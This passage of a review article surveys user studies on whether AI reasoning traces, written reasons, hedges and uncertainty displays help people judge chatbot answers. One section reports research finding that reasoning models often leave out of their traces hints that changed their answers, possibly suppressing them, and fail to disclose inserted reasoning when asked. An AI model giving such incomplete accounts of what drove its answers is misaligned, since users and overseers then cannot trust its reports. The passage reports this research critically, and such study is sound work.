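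It is unclear how far this applies to people. In the study with 28 people, a language model given the same yes-or-no prediction task agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the gap between quality and usefulness is larger for people, but did not test this.

### Reasons as a way to learn

People may also want reasons so they can learn about a subject or decide what to ask next. Accuracy on a single question doesn't measure these benefits. In the shingles example, the written reason is true, so someone who accepts the wrong "yes" still learns that the blisters contain live virus.

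The few tests of whether explanations help people learn are not very encouraging. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people who got explanations from a language model learned a problem-solving strategy no better than people who worked it out for themselves, although language models had rated the explanations highly. Explanations by experts, which were shorter, simpler and focused on the main rule, did help learners who had started out stronger, but this finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

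Writing reasons may teach people something different from reading them. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), calculus students wrote their own explanations and revised them with feedback from a language model. They later gave better explanations on new kinds of problem, but did not solve ordinary test problems more accurately than students who had written no explanations.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, giving reasons with an answer made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The reasons may have already told them what they wanted to know, but the drop was almost as large when the answer was wrong, which means many people were satisfied when they should have kept asking. The experiment can't show whether asking would have helped, because nobody saw a reply.

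ChatGPT's explanation did help one person in the think-aloud study, who asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, which an answer of only "before" or "after" would not have shown, then checked individual facts over three more rounds of conversation and reached the correct answer.

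## The model's visible reasoning

Written reasons usually argue for the answer. A reasoning trace might reveal more, because the model writes it before answering and may include doubts, abandoned approaches and changes of mind. In the shingles example, the trace mentions the difference between chickenpox and shingles but doesn't follow it up, which could alert a careful reader. But in the experiments so far, seeing a trace or a summary of one has usually made people trust the AI a little more and has rarely improved their decisions.

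### What a trace is and why products shorten it

A model computes its answer partly from the steps in its trace, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For example, a model that has written that a bathroom is 5 feet wide can use that number to calculate the floor area.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long traces. This method strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, the training does not reward traces that people can follow. This may be why people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found the traces of DeepSeek's R1 hard to read.

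Many products show only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-5, which does this, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that shows its whole reasoning trace. ChatGPT usually puts the reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can leave closed.

Developers probably summarise traces partly because they are long. A participant who saw full traces in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues called them "so incredibly long". Developers probably also want to prevent competitors from training their own models to imitate the traces. A summary can lose information that was in the trace, and the trace may already have left out something important.

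### Why a trace may omit what produced the answer

Researchers often test the faithfulness of traces with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. For example, if a user adds "my nurse says you can" to the shingles question and the model changes its answer from "no" to "yes", a trace that discusses only viruses and blisters would be unfaithful, even if it looked sensible.

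The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

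These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. On average, the models mentioned hints about the answer a user favoured only 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It is also difficult to decide whether a trace has acknowledged a hint, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

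People who see only the final answer may miss an admission in the trace. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the trace. A keyword search also can't reliably distinguish an admission of influence from a passing mention.

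Unfaithful traces can occur without planted hints. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats inconsistencies like this as evidence of unfaithfulness. It finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not completely faithful.

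The steps in a trace can affect the answer even when the trace omits something else that affected it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted their own text into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models' replies generally did not disclose this when researchers asked.

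A reader usually can't detect this kind of omission, because the argument in the trace may be complete without the missing influence. But an unfaithful trace could still help someone check an answer, as a justification can, and the experiments on users test whether it does.

### Answers with and without reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 adults in the United States ten logic questions in the style of the law school admission test, along with an AI chat they had to consult at least once per question. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right five times out of ten in all three conditions.

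| | Answer only | Summary with answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries and full traces both raised trust. Summaries made no detectable difference to people's scores, and with nearly 190 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of half a question. People who saw full traces scored 0.72 points lower than people who saw only answers. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that both summaries and full traces would improve scores.

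The full traces may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries, but the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on these questions, but one may have produced more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because they intended it to make people think for themselves. But someone who didn't press it had to work out the AI's conclusion from a long and possibly confusing trace. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is more reliable, because GPT-5 produced both.

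The paper reports people's scores but not how often they accepted the AI's answers, so it can't show whether full traces led people to follow more wrong advice. Participants' comments suggest the traces may have done so. The researchers judged that 35% of people with full traces used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of people with summaries. Only 21% of people with full traces described forming their own answer and comparing it with the AI's, compared with 29% of people with summaries. Some people found the full trace a burden, including one who asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

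### How people judged their own performance

People in all three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. They overestimated their scores by 1.7 points when they saw only answers, 2.0 with summaries and 2.4 with full traces. The gap varied almost entirely because their actual scores differed. Participants could earn an extra 40p by guessing their own score exactly, so they had a reason to be honest.

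The study's design partly explains the size of the overestimate. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI often got wrong. Someone who expected the AI to get eight or nine right, and mostly followed it, would reasonably expect a similar score. If the AI had been that accurate, the same estimate might have been about right.

People also seemed to have little insight into which of their answers were correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was only about 5 to 7 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and neither kind of trace widened this gap. People who said that they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18).

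Fernandes and colleagues think that people mistake a fluent, engaging conversation for a sign that they are doing well. Both groups who saw reasoning rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate their scores more. But people gave these ratings after finishing the questions, so thinking they had done well may have led them to rate the interaction more highly.

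### When people know something the AI doesn't

People often have information that an AI lacks. For example, a manager may have met a job candidate, while the AI has only seen a CV. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect this information.

Their 752 participants played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI both had each candidate's scores for education and experience, as well as ten past hiring decisions to learn from. In the next 20 rounds, participants also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. The correct decisions came from a formula that gave personality fit the most weight. In each round, people decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for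 every correct decision.

About 250 people saw no reasoning, another 250 saw one paragraph of it, and the rest saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only people knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
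| Improvement in accuracy once people knew personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people at first, but less accurate than them once they knew the personality scores. Following the AI more often was therefore helpful in the first half and risky in the second. People in every group used the scores and agreed with the AI less, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less than the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning kept people from making full use of what they knew.

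The accuracy results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. People who saw reasoning had already done slightly better in the first half, because they followed the more accurate AI more often. This alone would make their later improvement smaller, even if their decisions ended up as good as the other group's. Comparing the two groups' accuracy in the second half would be a better test of whether seeing reasoning made decisions worse.

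The participants also didn't see the AI's real trace. The researchers used a prompt to turn the trace from Google's Gemini into three reasons for its decision, written as if the AI were still working it out. The instructions for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide", which removed doubts that could have helped people judge the recommendation. In effect, the experiment tested one-sided reasons written in the style of a trace. Like other written reasons, they made people accept more of the AI's advice.

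### Flawed steps and confident wording

A reasoning trace can help people catch wrong answers only if they notice its flaws and react sensibly. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual questions with an AI's answers and reasoning. For half of the questions, the reasoning contained a planted mistake. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. They also trusted the information less when the reasoning was flawed (3.81 versus 4.09 out of 5).

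People can sensibly trust an assistant less after seeing a mistake in its reasoning, but the mistake doesn't show that the answer is wrong. In the paper's example, the AI was asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and it correctly answered no in both versions. The flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California, then said that it was on the Atlantic. Anyone who rejected the answer because of the first step would have rejected a correct answer.

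In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to look for flaws in an AI's reasoning. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of a situation, the AI's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers wrote sound reasoning with the help of a model, then made versions that skipped a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

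| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, but fewer than half of the missing steps. This is a concern because when the researchers had GPT-5.2 examine ordinary explanations from six models, it found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of them, more often than any other flaw. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people leave out obvious steps too. People would probably notice fewer flaws of every kind in everyday use, because nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error.

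People who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Noticing an error probably reduces trust, but low trust may also lead people to notice errors, since someone who dislikes the verdict might search harder for a mistake.

Both experiments also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, and they got different results:

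- **Sun and colleagues** added a sentence at the end, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." People accepted 96% of answers with a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with a hesitant one. Their trust changed in the same direction.
- **Park and colleagues** changed words within the reasoning, using terms such as "clear" and "definitely" or "might" and "perhaps". Confident wording made almost no difference to agreement or trust, but the share of people who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%.

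One likely reason for the difference is that a separate sentence about confidence is easier to notice than a few adverbs. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues also saw all three versions and could compare them, while each participant in the other study saw only one response. People often have their own views about what is morally acceptable, which may also make them less likely to defer to a confident AI.

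The figures from Park and colleagues combine sound and flawed reasoning, so the drop in reported errors doesn't necessarily mean that confident wording hides flaws. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, including errors that weren't there.

### Which format helps people find mistakes

A better layout might make long, continuous traces easier to check. Three experiments tested this, and only one found a clear improvement.

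In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people recruited from university classes. GPT-5 produced all the responses, and the researchers planted mistakes in some of them. In the mistake-finding part of the study, each person checked one problem in all six formats.

| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Located the planted mistake |
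|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps from the most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People did best on both measures of error-finding when they saw plain steps. The format with a plan was the most popular, but people located far fewer mistakes with it. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats even though these formats don't help them check answers as well.

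This conclusion is too broad for such a small study. Thirteen people liked the plan best and 11 liked plain steps best, so the preference is hardly clear. The series of smaller questions was also structured, yet people located mistakes with it almost as often as with plain steps. Each format received only about 50 judgments, split between correct and flawed versions, so the difference in false alarms between these two formats is about three people.

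The difference in how well people located mistakes with the plain steps and with the plan is large enough to take more seriously, although the planted mistakes may have been more obvious in some formats than in others. Also, unlike chatbot users, who normally see only one version of a solution, the participants saw several, some correct and some flawed, and could find a mistake by comparing them.

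The clearest improvement came in a study of interactive displays, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 125 participants was given ten solutions to school maths problems. Some saw ordinary text. Others saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a diagram, with a summary of the problem beside it and matching colours for each quantity. They could move through the solution with buttons.

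| | Ordinary text | Highlighted steps | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Seconds per question | 64.7 | 60 | 60 | 57.9 |

The interactive versions probably made it easier to compare each number in the solution with the problem. Highlighted paths helped similarly in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

But nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so the experiment barely tested whether people would wrongly reject correct ones. Someone who called every solution wrong would have been right nine times out of ten, so interactive displays could have produced some of this improvement simply by making people more suspicious. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026), however, cites evidence that highlighted reasoning helps people recognise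 correct answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

### Reasoning rewritten for the reader

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make reasoning easier to check by changing how the model writes it. Schröppel prompted the model to divide its solution into steps that each stated a goal, the facts used and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would redo the solution from there.

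The model solved maths problems about as well in this format as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (95.9% against 95.3% correct). Schröppel then had 80 people check four solutions each, two correct and two wrong. People who saw ordinary reasoning could also comment on a mistake and get a new solution.

| | Rewritten reasoning | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
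| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correctly judged whether the solution was right | 62% | 68% |
| Got the model to correct a mistake they had found | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging the solutions. Both measures of performance were lower with the rewritten reasoning, but neither difference was statistically significant.

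The correction rates cover only people who recognised at least one mistake. That was 13 of the 37 people with rewritten reasoning (35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning (56%). This difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the new format helped people find mistakes. The correction rates are very uncertain because they come from so few people.

Schröppel suggests that the length of the rewritten reasoning may have cancelled out its benefits. Each step repeated the information needed to check it, which made the responses about three times as long. The format would have looked like a success if only usefulness and ease of use had been measured.

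### Do task, length or timing explain the differences?

The sharpest disagreement is between two studies that used the same kind of question, so the task can't explain it. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's written reasons greatly improved students' scores on law school admission questions. Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from summaries of GPT-5's reasoning on such questions. The reasons may have spelled out the argument more fully than the summaries did, but nobody has compared the two directly. The studies also had different participants and used different questions. Fernandes and colleagues had far more participants, so the result for summaries deserves more weight.

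The type of task probably matters too, because a better layout can make a maths solution easier to check but can't show whether an argument about a job candidate has missed something important. However, Zhou and colleagues and Schröppel used maths problems from the same collection, and only Zhou and colleagues found that a new layout helped.

Length is a more promising explanation for that difference. Zhou and colleagues kept the content the same and usually showed one step at a time, while Schröppel's format tripled the amount of text. The low scores with full traces in the law school experiment also fit this explanation. In the hiring experiment, longer reasoning had about the same effect as the shorter version, but it was still only a few short paragraphs, so this result may not apply to traces that run to several pages.

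There is less evidence that timing matters. Sun and colleagues showed people the reasoning either with the answer, after a short delay, or only when they clicked a button, and found no significant difference in trust or acceptance. But they had only 22 or 23 people in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In the hiring experiment, people made their own decision before they saw any reasoning. The reasoning still made them more likely to agree with the AI, so deciding first doesn't fully protect people from its influence.

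A more decisive experiment would show some people one model's full traces and others a summary of the same traces, with the answer visible to everyone. This would separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the hidden answer, which the law school experiment could not do. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a similar follow-up. They also propose comparing questions people can easily check (for example, with a calculator or a search) with questions they can't.

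## Displays of the model's uncertainty

An uncertainty display is meant to warn people that an answer may be wrong, and some displays also show where the error might be. With written reasons and reasoning traces, people have to find the error themselves.

### Three ways to calculate uncertainty

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by whether they use token probabilities, the model's own statements, the similarity of repeated answers, or activations, which the next section covers.

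**Token probabilities.** Villavicencio and colleagues gave each word a score using the formula

word uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean log probability of the word's tokens).

Suppose a model writes "shingles" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, with a mean of −0.34. Since exp(−0.34) is 0.71, the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.71, or 29%.

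Averaging across a word's tokens can hide the model's uncertainty. If the first token of a three-token word had a probability of only 0.1 and the other two were nearly certain, the word's uncertainty score would be 54%. A one-token word with a probability of 0.1 would score 90%, although the model was just as uncertain about which word to write.

Developers can prompt any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, but Shorinwa and colleagues warn that stated confidence generally matches accuracy poorly. In their example, a model's answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica includes the phrase "100% confident" but fails a fact check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) combined this kind of prompting with token probabilities. They asked a model whether its own answer was true or false and used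 the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

**Comparing repeated answers.** Software can ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If seven out of ten mean "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 70%. Grouping by meaning lets "yes" and "certainly" count as the same answer. Asking repeatedly takes more computing power, and a mistake the model keeps repeating still gets a high confidence score.

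### Why an unlikely word need not be false

A word can be unlikely just because there are many other good ways to continue. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give the example of a model naming a new variable in a computer program. Many names would be suitable, so each has a low probability, but none is a mistake. Similarly, a model explaining shingles might split the probability between "catch" and "contract" while giving a high probability to a false "yes". A display based on token probabilities would then highlight the harmless word and leave the false one unmarked.

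Scores also tend to combine different kinds of uncertainty. Shorinwa and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance, as in tomorrow's temperature, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, as in a model that gets the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2 wrong. Looking up the answer would help only with the decimal place, but users can't tell from a single percentage which kind of uncertainty they face.

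### How researchers judge a score

Like a person's trust, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|).

Suppose 60 out of 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% but are right 70% of the time, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 50% and are right 45% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

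Even calibrated scores can be the same for correct and wrong answers, so researchers also measure how well scores separate the two. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One method, which compares repeated answers, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. At that level, if one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence score about a fifth of the time.

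### What people can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell how confident a model is from its ordinary explanations. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct, without seeing the models' confidence scores.

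| AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. People's estimates were only slightly better than random, even though the models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong. There was also a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own confidence did. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably contributed to this, since the researchers included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

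In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when the explanation began with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest when it began with "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates with long explanations than with short ones, and the lowest with only a statement of confidence. But long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

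Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it already did, such as those where people saw "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings than in the first experiment. This is encouraging, but no participant used an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence. People might pay more attention to the phrases if they learned that the wording reflected the model's confidence, or less if they saw "I am not sure" too often.

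Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and across both experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answer.

### "I'm not sure, but"

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase used to express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases could easily be due to chance.

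*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges (phrases that express doubt) with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but"). A fourth group had no AI.

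| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved people's accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without the AI did best, but this AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

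The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The improvement came from making people more cautious in general. An exploratory analysis compares answers with and without a hedge in the two groups that saw hedges:

| People's accuracy | AI correct, no hedge | AI correct, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
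| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of this size, adding hedges at random would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold is about 57%. Most assistants are probably more accurate than that on everyday questions, so a hedge has to appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful.

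First-person hedges may also have made people doubt answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. This would explain why first-person hedges had the larger overall effect even though general hedges made more difference to the answers they were attached to. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, although they considered it about as trustworthy.

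These participants became more accurate when they were more doubtful, unlike those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, probably because their questions were yes-or-no rather than multiple choice with four options.

### Highlights in computer code

Software can also mark the most doubtful parts of an answer. In the code study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 30 programmers each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. The researchers chose this last set by watching other programmers correct the same programs and highlighting the tokens that at least four out of six had edited.

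| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the corrected program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting unlikely tokens had no measurable benefit. In a program for converting numbers to base 7, this method marked correct words such as "if" and "return" but missed the stray "0" that caused the error. A second method highlighted only the "0". Programmers were significantly faster with the second method than with the first, but the differences in tests passed could have been due to chance.

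The better highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A real product would not have this advantage, because it would have to predict edits to code that nobody has checked yet. But the advantage makes the experiment a good test of what accurate highlights could achieve. Both kinds of highlight looked the same and covered almost the same amount of text, so people must have worked faster because of what the better ones marked.

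### Whole answers, steps and words

In their medical experiment with 192 people, Villavicencio and colleagues compared answers that displayed no uncertainty with three ways of displaying it: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each step of the argument, and red shading behind uncertain words.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
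| Agreed when it was correct | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Word highlights made people agree with the AI more, by 5.9 points when it was correct and 5.6 points when it was wrong, so they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This may be because most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so few are highlighted in red, and the answer may look as if it has passed a check.

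Scores for the whole answer and for steps made people less confident in their own answers. This may be a benefit, because people got about a third of the questions wrong but rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5.

People who saw the diagram of steps also checked the AI's answers less. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and clicked on links less often (31.8% against 55.7%). The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information".

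Some of the paper's figures conflict:

- **Agreement without uncertainty.** The text puts agreement with wrong answers at 51.7%, but a table gives 47.2%. The first figure fits the overall average. If the second were right, word highlights would have increased agreement with wrong answers by about 10 points, and would look more harmful.
- **Link clicks with the diagram.** The overall rate is 31.8%, but the paper also gives rates of 11.8% for correct answers and 20.4% for wrong ones. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so the size of the drop is unclear. The figures for web searches are consistent.
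- **Confidence in the AI.** The main analysis finds no significant difference between the groups. A later analysis reports that confidence was lowest without uncertainty and highest with the diagram, which is the reverse of the order in the main analysis. The claim that the diagram increased confidence in the AI is therefore unreliable.

The experiment also can't show whether words, steps or whole answers are the best place for a score, because the displays differed in more than location. The researchers obtained the word scores by a different method from the others, and the visual form varied too. The diagram also reorganised the argument, and its clear layout might have led people to check less even without any scores. Villavicencio and colleagues say that the differences reflect how real systems work at each level, which is a fair reason to compare the three as products.

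They suggest that accuracy may not have improved because the model was overconfident, but the scores on the bar don't fit this explanation very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the correct ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of these correct ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs. On a yes-or-no question, an answer with 87% uncertainty is probably wrong, so a user who took the bar literally would have submitted the opposite. Yet people who saw the bar agreed with 55% of wrong answers, slightly more than people who didn't.

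Participants may not have known how to read the bar. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined", and others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. Some used the bar as a reason to investigate, including one who said that at around 50% they "had to really dig". People with the bar reported searching the web for 53% of wrong answers and 38% of correct ones. But people without it also reported searching more when the AI was wrong (57% of wrong answers and 48% of correct ones), so the bar may have added little to this difference.

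### Trust after confident mistakes

Researchers were testing confidence scores before chatbots became popular. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) studied them alongside explanations in AI-assisted decisions. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people decided correctly no more often with explanations than with a confidence score alone.

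Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested the effect of temporarily misleading confidence scores. Participants saw 60 invented questions with answers and confidence scores from a simulated AI. For each question, they judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and learned whether they had been right. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with scores of 45% to 85% on correct answers and 20% to 55% on wrong ones. For one group, questions 11 to 15 all had wrong answers with scores of at least 70%.

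After these five mistakes, this group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal scores. They also judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group. Correct answers with misleadingly low scores reduced bets less.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes. One mistake had no clear effect on bets. People who saw five still bet less at the end of the session than people who saw none (5.3 cents against 6.8), even though they had become almost as good at judging the answers (90% against 92%). Their caution cost them money because the confidence scores were useful again. The results for each number of mistakes are rough, since the experiments together produced only about 18,000 judgments, or roughly 300 sessions.

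The study also shows that people can use a good score very well. The scores were designed so that, when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the correct answer normally had the higher score about 96% of the time, far more often than real methods achieve. Every answer scored above 55% was correct, so the scores weren't strictly calibrated, but people could learn what they meant from the feedback after each bet. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, so they may not discover that a score is useful or that it has stopped being useful.

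### Showing several answers

An interface can show all of a model's repeated answers instead of turning them into a score. Swoopes and colleagues did this with ten GPT-4 answers, in the small study where some people saw agreement between the answers as a reason not to check. The researchers also tried highlighting similar passages in matching colours to make the answers easier to compare, but this made no significant difference to the questionnaire scores.

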